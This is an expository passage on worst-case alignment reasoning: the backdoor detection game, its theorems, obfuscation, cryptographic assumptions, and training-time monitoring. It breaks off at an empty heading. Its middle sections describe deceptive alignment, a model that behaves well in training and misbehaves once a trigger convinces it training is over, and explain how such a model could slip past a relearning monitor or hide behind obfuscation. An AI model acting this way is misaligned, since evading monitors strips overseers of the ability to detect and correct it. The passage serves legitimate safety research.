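In a forum discussion of the builder-breaker game, one critic complained that it pushes researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring a tiny and contorted part of the space of solutions. Suppose developers reward an agent for approaching a diamond. The breaker points out that these rewards fit an agent that models its own training and wants high rewards just as well as one that wants diamonds. The critic conjectured that a network early in training doesn't model the training process in detail, so the rewards would strengthen something like a concept of diamonds. Experiments might show whether this is right, but a builder who abandons the method because of the counterexample would never run them.

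A defender of the game replied that it also works with probabilities. The builder can make the weaker claim that a plan will probably work, but must then state the assumptions that make each counterexample unlikely. The breaker attacks those assumptions, and the builder can respond by testing any that are testable. The critic largely accepted this and said the complaint was about how people tend to play the game. The two still disagreed about how much experiments on today's networks reveal about far more capable ones.

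In a probabilistic game, the breaker would instead have to prove that every strategy fails with probability above, say, 1%, which requires a probability distribution over the instances in *I*. A single strange world, which is enough to refute a worst-case guarantee, would hardly matter if the distribution gave it a probability of one in a billion. The players would then argue about the distribution, and that argument seems no easier to settle than one about plausibility.

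*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a forum essay, separates several reasons for assuming the worst, which call for different answers to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. If an unaligned AI is looking for a harmful plan that ten human reviewers will miss, developers can't rely on such plans being rare, because the AI is searching for them. Gradient descent, by contrast, doesn't search for misaligned models. It might produce one because most of the models it could find are misaligned, but if half of them were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting an aligned one.

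Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a scheme that is secure against such an eavesdropper is also secure against any weaker one. Christiano and colleagues assume the worst for a similar reason. They fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another, so they want one that works however far developers scale up their models.

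This is a good reason for a builder to be pessimistic, but it doesn't apply to a breaker proving a theorem. A method that works under pessimistic assumptions also works under milder ones, but a proof that no method works under pessimistic assumptions doesn't show that none works under milder ones.

One commenter on the essay, who had written a thesis on worst-case assumptions in machine learning, expected most such assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible. If the labels of unseen examples could be anything, then any fixed prediction rule has some set of labels that makes it wrong every time. Another commenter replied that it depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee accurate predictions in the worst case, but it is possible to guarantee low regret, meaning doing almost as well as the best of some fixed set of alternatives. Suppose someone hears ten weather forecasters every day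 and has to predict whether it will rain. Over 1,000 days, a known randomised method makes on average at most about 34 more mistakes than the best of the ten, whatever the weather. The second commenter hoped that getting a robot not to murder its owner would also prove achievable in the worst case, but said that this remains to be seen.

A worst-case theorem depends heavily on what the adversary controls. Informal builder-breaker games leave this to the players' judgement.

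### A game with exact rules

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and normally on nearly everything else. For example, someone might alter a face-recognition lock so that it also opens for one stranger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defined a game in which an attacker inserts a backdoor and a defender tries to catch it. Christiano and his coauthor Xu had also worked on the ELK report.

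The functions in the game answer 0 or 1, and they all come from a fixed class, such as all neural networks of a certain design. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution *D* over inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. A random draw from *D* determines the trigger, *x*\*.
3. The attacker sees *x*\* and chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but the inputs on which the two functions differ can have a total probability of at most ε.
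4. The defender receives either *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

If *f*\* violates the conditions in the third move, the defender wins whenever *f*\* comes up. The defender gets a complete description of the function, its outputs on as many random inputs as the defender likes, and a particular input to judge. Earlier work had shown that, under cryptographic assumptions, recognising a backdoored model can be infeasible without such an input.

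The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A defender can win half the time by guessing, so a confidence of 1/2 is worthless.

This definition combines worst-case and average-case requirements. A single detection method must handle every distribution, every original function and, for each trigger, the backdoored function that is hardest to detect, but it only has to win often enough on average over the triggers. For an impossibility proof, *S* is the set of detection methods, an instance in *I* is an attacker's complete plan, and failure means winning with probability below 1 − δ. The rules specify which attacks count, so nobody has to judge whether an attack is plausible.

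### Who picks the trigger

If the attacker could also pick the trigger, they could take two functions that agree on nearly every input, treat either as the original, and use an input on which the functions differ as the trigger. The functions are interchangeable, so nothing about them identifies the backdoored one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues say that this symmetry would make defence impossible.

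A ten-bit version of their example has 1,024 possible inputs, all equally likely. For each input *x*, the class contains one function, 1<sub>*x*</sub>, which returns 1 on *x* and 0 on every other input.

An attacker who can pick the trigger chooses two inputs at random, *a* and *b*. The original function is 1<sub>*a*</sub>, the backdoored function is 1<sub>*b*</sub>, and the trigger is *a*. The functions differ only on *a* and *b*, so the rules allow this if ε is at least 2/1,024. (If *a* and *b* are the same, the attacker keeps 1<sub>*b*</sub> as the backdoored function and draws a different original at random.) In both the clean and backdoored cases, the defender sees a random function from the class and an unrelated random input, so no method wins more than half the time.

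The attacker has removed an oddity that the original function *f* already had. The same trick works if a random draw picks the trigger but the attacker may choose *f* afterwards. Once the draw has produced *a*, the attacker chooses 1<sub>*a*</sub> as the original function. The attacker must therefore choose *f* before the draw.

With the moves in the right order, the attacker commits to an original function, 1<sub>*s*</sub>, before the input *a* is drawn. Unless *a* = *s*, the original answers 0 on *a*, so the backdoored function must answer 1 on *a*, and the only function in the class that does so is 1<sub>*a*</sub>. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function answers 1 on the input that came with it. This is wrong for one input in 1,024 in the clean case. In the backdoored case, the defender misses the trigger only if *a* = *s*, which also has a chance of one in 1,024. So the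 defender wins with probability 1,023/1,024, although the class, the distribution and ε are the same as before.

The symmetry argument needs a class with enough functions. If a class contained only two functions that differed on a single rare input, the defender could reject that input every time and hardly ever be wrong, even if the attacker picked the trigger.

### How rare the backdoor has to be

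Whether a random trigger protects the defender depends on how flexible the class is, which computer scientists measure by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. To label ten inputs in every possible way, a class needs at least 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 functions, one for each pattern of labels. The class in the example above also has 1,024 functions, but its VC dimension is 1. It can label any single input 0 or 1, but no function in it labels two different inputs 1. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

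Let *d* be the VC dimension. Theorem 4.1 in the backdoor paper says that if the defender has unlimited computing power, the best confidence it can achieve is 1 minus a constant times *d*ε, or 1/2 if that is larger. The full proof gives definite numbers. Some detection method always wins with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2, except that neither bound falls below 1/2. For a class with *d* = 1,000, this gives:

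| ε | The defender can guarantee | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.985 | 0.9995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5005 |

A gap remains between the two bounds, but they show that the defender does well when ε is much smaller than 1/*d* and can do little better than guess when ε is about 1/*d*.

The limit on the defender comes from an attack that works even though the trigger is random. The attacker finds 1,000 inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, then gives one of them, *s*, most of the probability and each of the other 999 probability ε. The original function outputs 0 on *s* and a random label on each of the others. When the trigger is one of the 999, the attacker switches to the function that gives the opposite label there and agrees with the original on the rest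 of the 1,000. The rules allow this because the two functions differ on only one input, which has probability ε.

Flipping one answer in a random list of answers produces another random list, so the defender again sees the same thing in both cases. This is the two-world argument that limits the SmartVault's owner, with random functions in place of rooms. The defender can safely accept on *s*, where the attacker can't insert a legal backdoor, but has to guess on the other inputs. If ε is 1 in 10,000, those other inputs have a total probability of 0.0999. The defender loses half of those cases, and so wins with probability about 0.95.

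### Relearning the function and taking a vote

When ε is small enough, the defender can win by working out the original function's output. It has a function *f*′ and an input *x*′, and doesn't know whether *f*′ is the original function *f* or a backdoored copy. If it can find *f*(*x*′), it only has to compare that with *f*′(*x*′), because the two differ exactly when there is a backdoor.

The defender estimates *f*(*x*′) by learning the function from scratch. It draws random inputs, labels them with *f*′, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on *x*′ from these examples alone. It repeats this many times with new random inputs. If more than half of the predictions differ from *f*′(*x*′), it rejects.

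Each run needs enough examples for the learner to predict well, but few enough that they are unlikely to include an input on which the backdoored function differs from the original. If they do include one, the learner may learn the backdoor too. The proof uses about 1/(5ε) examples per run. Each example has at most an ε chance of being affected by the backdoor, so the chance that a run contains any affected example is at most 1/5.

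With *d* = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, each run uses 200,000 examples. A classic algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth then predicts the answer on a new random input with an error rate of at most about 0.5%. In the clean case, the majority is wrong only if at least half of the votes are wrong. Since at most about 0.5% are wrong on average, the chance of this is at most about 1%.

In the backdoored case, the vote can go wrong only if at least a quarter of the runs contain affected examples, or if at least a quarter would fail even with perfect examples. The expected share of runs with affected examples is at most a fifth, so with 2,000 runs the chance that the share reaches a quarter is below one in 20,000. The chance that at least a quarter would fail with perfect examples is at most about 2%. Averaging the clean and backdoored cases gives the 0.985 in the table.

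The random trigger matters because the algorithm's error rate applies to an input drawn at random from *D*. The trigger is drawn without regard to where the learner is weak, so the learner will probably predict the original answer on it. An attacker that could choose the trigger could look for one of the rare inputs on which relearning usually goes wrong.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues describe the defence as a kind of regularisation, which replaces the suspect function with a similar but more normal one. When ε is small compared with 1/*d*, the backdoored function must be unusual for its class, and learning from a limited sample removes what makes it unusual. However, the algorithm takes exponential time, and under standard cryptographic assumptions there are classes that no defender with limited computing time can protect.

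They also prove a slightly weaker result for a defence that doesn't relearn anything. The defender picks a function at random from the whole class, giving each candidate a weight that falls exponentially with the share of inputs on which it disagrees with *f*′. If the candidate and *f*′ give different answers on *x*′, the defender rejects. Because *f* and *f*\* are so close, the random choice has nearly the same distribution whichever of them the defender has. The bound is worse by a logarithmic factor, but the defence needs only one random choice. They consider this defence more promising against real backdoors, partly because small random changes to the existing model's parameters might approximate it.

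### The analogy with deceptive alignment

The Alignment Research Center is interested in backdoors partly because they resemble deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training to get a chance to misbehave later. In the analogy, *D* is the distribution of training inputs, *f* is a fully cooperative model and *f*\* is a deceptive one. The trigger is an input that leads the deceptive model to conclude that it is no longer in training. The defender is a monitoring system that examines each input as it arrives.

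The analogy treats ordinary training as the attacker, since nobody inserts this backdoor on purpose. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that an attacker without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint on the attacker may be unrealistic.

At first the theorem seems to favour the defender. A model with a billion parameters might be trained on about a billion examples and have a VC dimension *d* of about a billion. If it misbehaved on one training input in a million, it would do so about 1,000 times during training, and training would presumably remove the behaviour. A deceptive model that survives training must therefore misbehave on a much smaller share of inputs, so ε should be small compared with 1/*d*, which is the range in which the defender can win.

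But relearning succeeds in the game because the trigger is random. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's careful reasoning about whether it is in training, so there is no reason to expect relearning to be reliable on the inputs that trigger it. Relearning is also much like the training that made the model deceptive. If 2,000 relearned models all infer from the same clue that training is over, they all misbehave on that input, their vote matches the original model's answer, and the defender accepts.

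The Alignment Research Center says the defence seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy, and it doubts that other kinds of regularisation would do better. One worry is that a regulariser might favour deceptive alignment, because reasoning from goals to actions is a very general way of producing good behaviour.

The game also lets the attacker pick the distribution and both functions with full knowledge of the defence, whereas gradient descent doesn't optimise for evading a particular monitor. The game's assumptions are therefore too pessimistic about the functions, but they are too optimistic about the trigger. A defence that wins the game may fail against a deceptive model, and training may never produce an attack that wins it. Both halves of Theorem 4.1 are correct about the game, but applying either to deceptive alignment requires a further argument.

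Christiano, Hilton and colleagues have more hope for defences that examine how the model computes its answer on the suspicious input. A deceptive model must have a mechanism that detects when training is over. That mechanism would be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. A defender who could spot the difference wouldn't need the trigger to be random. But they have few examples of such defences.

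### Changing what the attacker controls

Other versions of the game restrict the attacker differently or give the defender another task. In a concurrent version by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, the defender only has to produce answers that are accurate on average, without identifying the trigger, and it can query the suspect model but can't look inside it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues would also like versions in which the defender knows more about where the function came from, since the developers of a deceptive model would have its entire training history.

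*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies an attacker who can't choose the backdoored function directly. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule can affect the model only through the labels of the training examples. These examples must come from the same distribution the attacker later uses to test the backdoor. The training procedure is public apart from the secret rule. The defender can inspect the whole model and has at least as many examples as the attacker used, each correctly labeled as a trigger or not.

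Under these rules, the defender can reconstruct any backdoor the attacker can install. The proof is short. If the attacker's procedure reliably turns labelled examples into a model that reacts to the right triggers, the defender can run the same procedure on its own labelled examples. The resulting model reacts to nearly the same triggers, so the defender has recovered the trigger rule to within the attacker's own error rate. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it either.

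Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When recovering the rule required solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, neither did better than chance.

Restricting the breaker to training data is closer to how models acquire their behaviour than letting it write any function in the class. But the defender then needs labelled triggers, whereas in the game with a random trigger it gets one suspicious input and isn't told whether that input is a trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that full access to a model doesn't by itself produce representative examples of its triggers, and that the result covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A deceptive model's training data also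 needn't contain any examples of the situations in which it misbehaves, so its developers could rerun the entire training procedure and still have no labels identifying those inputs.

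## Computing limits and unproven hardness assumptions

The outcome of the backdoor game depends on how long the defender may compute. Suppose inputs are 100 bits long, the functions come from a class with VC dimension one million, and the attacker changes the answer on one of the 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely inputs. By the theorem on rare backdoors, a defender with unlimited time loses less than once in 10<sup>22</sup> games. But Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that if the class contains all circuits up to a certain size, a defender with limited time can do barely better than guessing. A proof that a worst-case problem is unsolvable therefore has to state how long the solver may compute.

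### What "about as much" could mean

The simplest way to make ELK's limit on extra compute exact is to set a fixed percentage, say 10% more than the unaligned model uses. A limit that is stricter for large models would let the extra compute grow only in proportion to the square root of the unaligned model's compute. Complexity theorists would usually allow any polynomial, so the extra compute could be the square of the unaligned model's compute, or even its hundredth power, as long as the exponent doesn't increase with the size of the problem.

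| Extra operations allowed | Original cost 10<sup>6</sup> | Original cost 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the original | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 10% of the original | 10<sup>5</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Square of the original | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>48</sup> |

A machine that does 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would finish a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 12 days. The 10% overhead would add a little more than a day, and squaring the number of operations would add about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years.

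A breaker should prove impossibility under the loosest possible computing limit, because a proof that no polynomial-time method works also rules out every method with a 10% overhead. A builder needs a tight limit, because a polynomial-time method may still need too much computation to be practical.

Polynomial time also describes only problems whose size can grow without limit. Any computation on one particular model takes a fixed number of steps, and some polynomial is always larger than that number. A theorem about one real model would therefore need specific numbers, such as "no defender wins 51% of games using fewer than 10<sup>30</sup> operations". Cryptographers, who have the same difficulty, prove that a scheme becomes secure as its keys grow, and then choose a key length by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need.

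The computing limit can apply to training, to running the trained model or, as in ELK, to both. The backdoor game counts only the time the defender spends on the function and input it receives.

### Defending without learning

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if, for every δ, a defender can win with probability at least 1 − δ in time polynomial in the input length *n* and 1/δ. They require this only for backdoors rarer than some polynomial threshold, since even a defender with unlimited computing time loses to backdoors that are too common.

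They compare this with a standard definition of efficient learning. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can turn random labelled examples into a function that is probably right on nearly all inputs. Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can relearn and vote as before, using the efficient learner instead of the exponential-time one.

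This defence runs in polynomial time, but it still needs much more computation than "about as much" allows. For 99% confidence, the proof uses 922 relearned functions. A developer who monitors many inputs could perhaps train these once and reuse them, but every input would still need 922 extra evaluations.

A defender can sometimes win without learning, though. One example is a class of 2<sup>*n*</sup> functions whose answers are all independent coin tosses. A polynomial-time learner can't search them all for one that fits its examples, and the examples give it no other way to predict the remaining answers. But any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal backdoor to insert and the defender wins by default.

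Christiano, Hilton and colleagues let each function overwrite its answer on one input, so that the attacker has a change it is allowed to make. The function's description lists that input separately, so the defender only has to check whether it matches the input under suspicion. Their proof lets programs consult a shared source of random answers, because each function would otherwise need an exponentially large table. They conjecture that a cryptographic substitute for the table would work.

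They have a more natural example in decision trees. In a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits leads to a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, no path tests the same bit twice, and all inputs are equally likely. An input reaches a particular leaf *k* questions deep with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. The total chance of ending at a leaf 20 or more questions deep is therefore at most 1,000/2<sup>20</sup>, which is just under 0.1%.

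On the trigger, the original tree and the backdoored tree end at leaves with different answers. If these leaves are *a* and *b* questions deep, the trees disagree on every input that follows the same two paths, and such inputs make up at least 2<sup>−(*a*+*b*)</sup> of the total. If the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion), then *a* + *b* must be more than 40, so at least one of the leaves is more than 20 questions deep. The original tree's leaf is almost never that deep, because the trigger is random. The defender can therefore reject any input that ends 20 or more questions deep and win at least 99.9% of the time.

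This defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, so it would satisfy even a strict version of the computing-time requirement. The proof covers only the case where all inputs are equally likely.

The defence examines how the tree reached its answer. A similar defence for other kinds of function might look for parts that are rarely active, but Thomas Read found an obstacle. Suppose a formula outputs 1 when its last two inputs are both 1, and a backdoored version also outputs 1 when every input except the last is 1. Written plainly, the backdoored formula has a part that switches on for only one random input in 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no gate looks unusual. A defender might get around this by rewriting the formula first, but that may not help if the attacker has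 better ways to disguise code.

### Obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Programmers have long obfuscated their code to protect it, but other people have regularly managed to unscramble it. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a precise standard for doing this securely. It applies to any two programs of the same size that give the same output on every input, such as one that calculates (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) and one that calculates *a*² − *b*². If one of them is chosen at random and obfuscated, no polynomial-time method can identify which it was with a probability more than negligibly better than 1/2. *Obfuscation* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026) explains that iO hides the code, not the data. Hiding everything except the program's outputs would be a stronger guarantee, but it is impossible in general.

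The negative result for the backdoor game is about Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that can express essentially anything a neural network can. If efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions both exist, then polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable (Theorem 5.5). One-way functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Under these assumptions, the attacker can insert a backdoor on a single input, and no polynomial-time defender will win noticeably more than half the time. This includes a defender whose running time is the hundredth power of the time it takes to run the circuit.

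Christiano, Hilton and colleagues don't know whether circuits with few layers of gates, which fall between these results, are efficiently defendable. Under a common cryptographic assumption, such circuits aren't efficiently learnable, so a defence would probably have to examine how the circuit works.

Theorem 5.5 also describes what happens as sizes grow, which can tell us little about one real program. The theorem's obfuscator runs in polynomial time, but running the mainstream obfuscation schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, according to vitalik.eth.limo's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026). A newer scheme, diamond iO, is much faster but still infeasible, and it depends on less tested assumptions. So the theorem doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this way in a model that exists today.

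### What a conditional impossibility is worth

Theorem 5.5 proves impossibility only under assumptions that nobody has proved. As benwr (2026) explains in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, cryptographers have proved essentially no problems hard in the way they need. Multiplying two large primes is easy and recovering them from the product seems hard, but nobody has ruled out a fast method. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. An unconditional version of Theorem 5.5 is therefore out of reach for now.

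The theorem is still useful because it implies that an efficient defence for all polynomial-size circuits would prove that either one-way functions or efficient iO can't exist. A builder looking for such a defence is attempting something that would overturn a large part of cryptography, and can reasonably decide to work on something else.

But much of the evidence for such assumptions is that many people have tried and failed to refute them. The only evidence from the builder-breaker game was also a series of failed attempts. The conditional theorem replaces a few years of failed alignment proposals with decades of failed attacks by a much larger field, which is better evidence but of the same kind.

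Such evidence can mislead. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in some strong hardness assumptions, including the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove them soon. SETH and the weaker exponential time hypothesis (ETH) both turned out to be false in October 2026.

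ETH was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. Trying every combination takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Under ETH, for some fixed *c* > 0, every algorithm would need at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that, for every *c* > 0, takes fewer than 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps once *n* is large enough. According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm with no human input. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler proof, so the many failed attempts to refute ETH hadn't meant that a refutation had to be complicated.

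Theorists cared about ETH because it implied that many other problems were hard, such as finding a clique, a group of people who all know each other. Checking every group of *k* people out of *n* takes roughly *n*<sup>*k*</sup> steps, and if ETH were true, no algorithm could do fundamentally better. This theorem is still correct, but because ETH is false, it no longer gives any reason to think that cliques are hard to find. It doesn't provide a faster way to find them, either. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) says that the consequences of ETH and SETH may still be true. For example, the new algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

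The same reasoning applies to Theorem 5.5. If someone proved that efficient iO is impossible, the theorem would no longer rule anything out, but showing that a defence exists would take a separate proof. A proof that P = NP would be enough, because a polynomial-time algorithm could then find a small circuit that fits any set of examples, making polynomial-size circuits efficiently learnable and therefore efficiently defendable.

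The refutation of ETH does not by itself refute the assumptions of Theorem 5.5. Those assumptions only rule out polynomial-time attacks, and the new 3-SAT algorithm takes much longer than polynomial time. The refutation also changes little for anyone solving a real formula, because ETH is a claim about how running time grows as formulas get larger. In OpenAI's version of the algorithm, the exponent is at most a constant times *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). Ignoring the constant and using base-2 logarithms, the factor that multiplies *n* is 1 at 2<sup>16</sup> variables and falls to 1/2 only at 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard practical method for such problems.

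Small details of a conditional theorem's assumption can determine whether the theorem still applies. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, whose hardness some new encryption standards rely on. Lattice problems without that structure apparently remain unbroken. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (ChatGPT and Smart, 2026) extends the method behind the ETH refutation to some structured lattice problems, but only under further hypotheses and without claiming a practical attack. Theorem 5.5 is less vulnerable to a single break than a particular encryption scheme would be, because it assumes only that some efficient obfuscator exists. Breaking one obfuscator would remove a reason to believe this assumption but wouldn't disprove it.

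An impossibility theorem with a tighter limit on computing time might be more vulnerable to a failed assumption. To prove that a method exists but must take at least the square of the original's computing time, a breaker would need an assumption about exact running times. Theorists have often used SETH for this, along with conjectures about specific problems such as 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The 3SUM conjecture was that no algorithm can solve the problem in substantially fewer than *n*² steps, and it too was disproved in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old draft on why people believed the conjecture. The main reason it gave was that many people had tried to find a faster algorithm, which its author said even then was not mathematical evidence.

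### Watching the training process

The main reply to Theorem 5.5 is that, even if its assumptions hold, the developers of a deceptive model would have its training history, which the defender in the game lacks. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues suggest that this history may be enough to detect the trigger even if the finished model is obfuscated. In their proof, the attacker uses a secret key to make the backdoored circuit, and a defender who had the key could easily spot the trigger.

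They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the precise cryptographic construction in the proof. Obfuscation in a looser sense is much more plausible, since researchers already find ordinary networks hard to reverse-engineer. The theorem doesn't cover this looser kind, so it leaves open whether a defence against it is possible.

Theorem 5.5 doesn't settle the game in which the defender also has the training record. An unlimited defender can already win with the finished function alone, so the record matters because it might spare a limited defender an impossible search. How much it helps depends on what it contains. If an attacker put an obfuscated program into the starting parameters, watching the rest of training might reveal very little. Developers normally start from random parameters and change them in small steps, which makes it more reasonable to hope that a defender could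 use the record to see each part of the model before it becomes unreadable. A worst-case theorem would need to turn this hope about gradient descent into an explicit restriction on the breaker.

The Alignment Research Center has built its 2026 research agenda around this hope. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that if someone could adversarially obfuscate a model's weights, the standard ways of analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. It proposes monitoring training and recording each new structure as it enters the weights. These records would be advice for an estimator, a program that calculates how often the model will do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. The developers would then train the model to lower that estimate.

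The advice is meant to keep the estimator from falling behind the model. If the model learns a scientific fact that humans don't know, such as that a chemical destroys the ozone layer, the advice also includes that fact. A harmful plan that relied on it should then raise the estimate. The essay says that arguments from cryptography suggest extracting all such facts from a finished model is infeasible, but that extracting them during training seems likely to work. It accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that is known to be honest. For economic reasons, developers would probably use the second model to align the ordinary network, which they would then deploy.

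The game-playing system AlphaZero shows why a training record might be valuable. It had no training set, so the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce its weights exactly. These make a very short description of a large network, but recovering the weights from it means repeating the whole training run. The essay suggests that good advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

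So far, the Alignment Research Center's best estimators work on average over networks with random weights. One of them calculates the average output of a simple kind of network with less computation than running the network on sample inputs. Trained weights are far from random, and the advice has to account for their structure. The essay expects the finished method to add "manageable" computational overhead but doesn't give a figure, so the limit on overhead is no more exact than it was in 2021. Its author also admits that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice, and says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a huge red flag.

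## Formal statements that come out true or false for the wrong reason

The Alignment Research Center's plan to record structure during training assumes that such structure exists. A trained network predicts its training data well, which would be very surprising in a random network. If a network could do this without any reason short enough to record in practice, watching it train wouldn't help.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a principle that would rule this out: when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Mathematicians expect the digit 3 to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody has proved it. If the share were 11%, Gowers would expect an explanation to exist, though perhaps not a proof.

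The informal no-coincidence principle is too vague to refute, because a believer can always reply that the reason for a coincidence hasn't been found yet. In February 2025, Eric Neyman proposed a precise version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Neyman wrote that if this version is false, the group may lose faith that neural networks can be explained and change its research direction.

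### Two versions that didn't work

The group began with circuits that have *n* input bits and one output bit, and treated always outputting 1 as the coincidence to be explained. It conjectured that a polynomial-time verifier *V* could recognise circuits with this property with the help of an advice string π, which serves as the explanation and has length at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. *V* must accept every circuit that always outputs 1 when given some suitable advice, and must reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

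Suppose first that random circuits behave like random functions. Then *V* can ignore the advice, run the circuit on 100 inputs, and accept if every output is 1. It accepts every circuit that always outputs 1, and it accepts a random circuit with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>. The conjecture is therefore true, even though *V* doesn't use any explanation of the circuit's behavior.

Random circuits often don't behave like random functions. Most of those built in many layers give the same output for every input. If even 2% of random circuits always output 1, *V* has to accept them, so it can't reject 99% of random circuits, and the conjecture is false. The conjecture is therefore true or false depending on how the circuits are drawn, and neither result bears on whether coincidences have reasons.

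The next version used circuits with 2*n* input bits and *n* output bits, and the coincidence was that the circuit never outputs all zeros. This defeats the sampling trick. With *n* = 100, a random function outputs all zeros on about 2<sup>100</sup> of its 2<sup>200</sup> inputs, but someone trying inputs at random would need about 10<sup>30</sup> attempts to find one. The other fault remained, because a circuit that gives the same output for every input never outputs all zeros unless that output is all zeros. If most random circuits do this, most of them have the property, and it isn't a coincidence.

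### Reversible circuits

A circuit is reversible if each of its gates turns different inputs into different outputs. The whole circuit then does the same, so it can't collapse to a constant. For a reversible circuit *C* with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier *V* such that:

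- for every *C* with *P*(*C*) true, there is an advice string π of length polynomial in the size of *C* such that *V*(*C*, π) = 1
- for 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, no such π exists.

To see how unlikely *P* is, treat a random circuit as a random permutation of its inputs. There are 2<sup>2*n*</sup> inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 2<sup>−*n*</sup> of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is

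(1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>)<sup>2<sup>2*n*</sup></sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>

With *n* = 10, there are 1,048,576 such inputs, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding, so on average 1,024 would succeed. The chance that none does is about *e*<sup>−1,024</sup>, or 10<sup>−445</sup>.

Real circuits have the property much more often than that. A circuit that flips every bit has it, because an input that ends in zeros comes out ending in ones. Even a single bit is enough if it starts among the last *n*, passes through every layer either unchanged or flipped, and comes out as a 1 among the last *n*. The Alignment Research Center suggests drawing random circuits with *n*<sup>2</sup> layers of *n* gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. With *n* = 10, the chance that some bit survives this way is more than 10<sup>−107</sup>, which is far larger than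 10<sup>−445</sup>. A circuit with the property therefore almost certainly has it because of some structure, and the conjecture is that short advice is always enough to identify that structure.

The word "always" is a strong requirement because it includes flukes, meaning circuits that have the property by chance. There are more than 10<sup>4,600</sup> circuits of this kind with *n* = 10, so a vast number of them should be flukes. With *n* = 20, there are fewer than 10<sup>70,000</sup> circuits, and the estimated chance that any given one has the property is only about 10<sup>−455,000</sup>. We would therefore expect no flukes for large *n*.

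### From 99% to 100%

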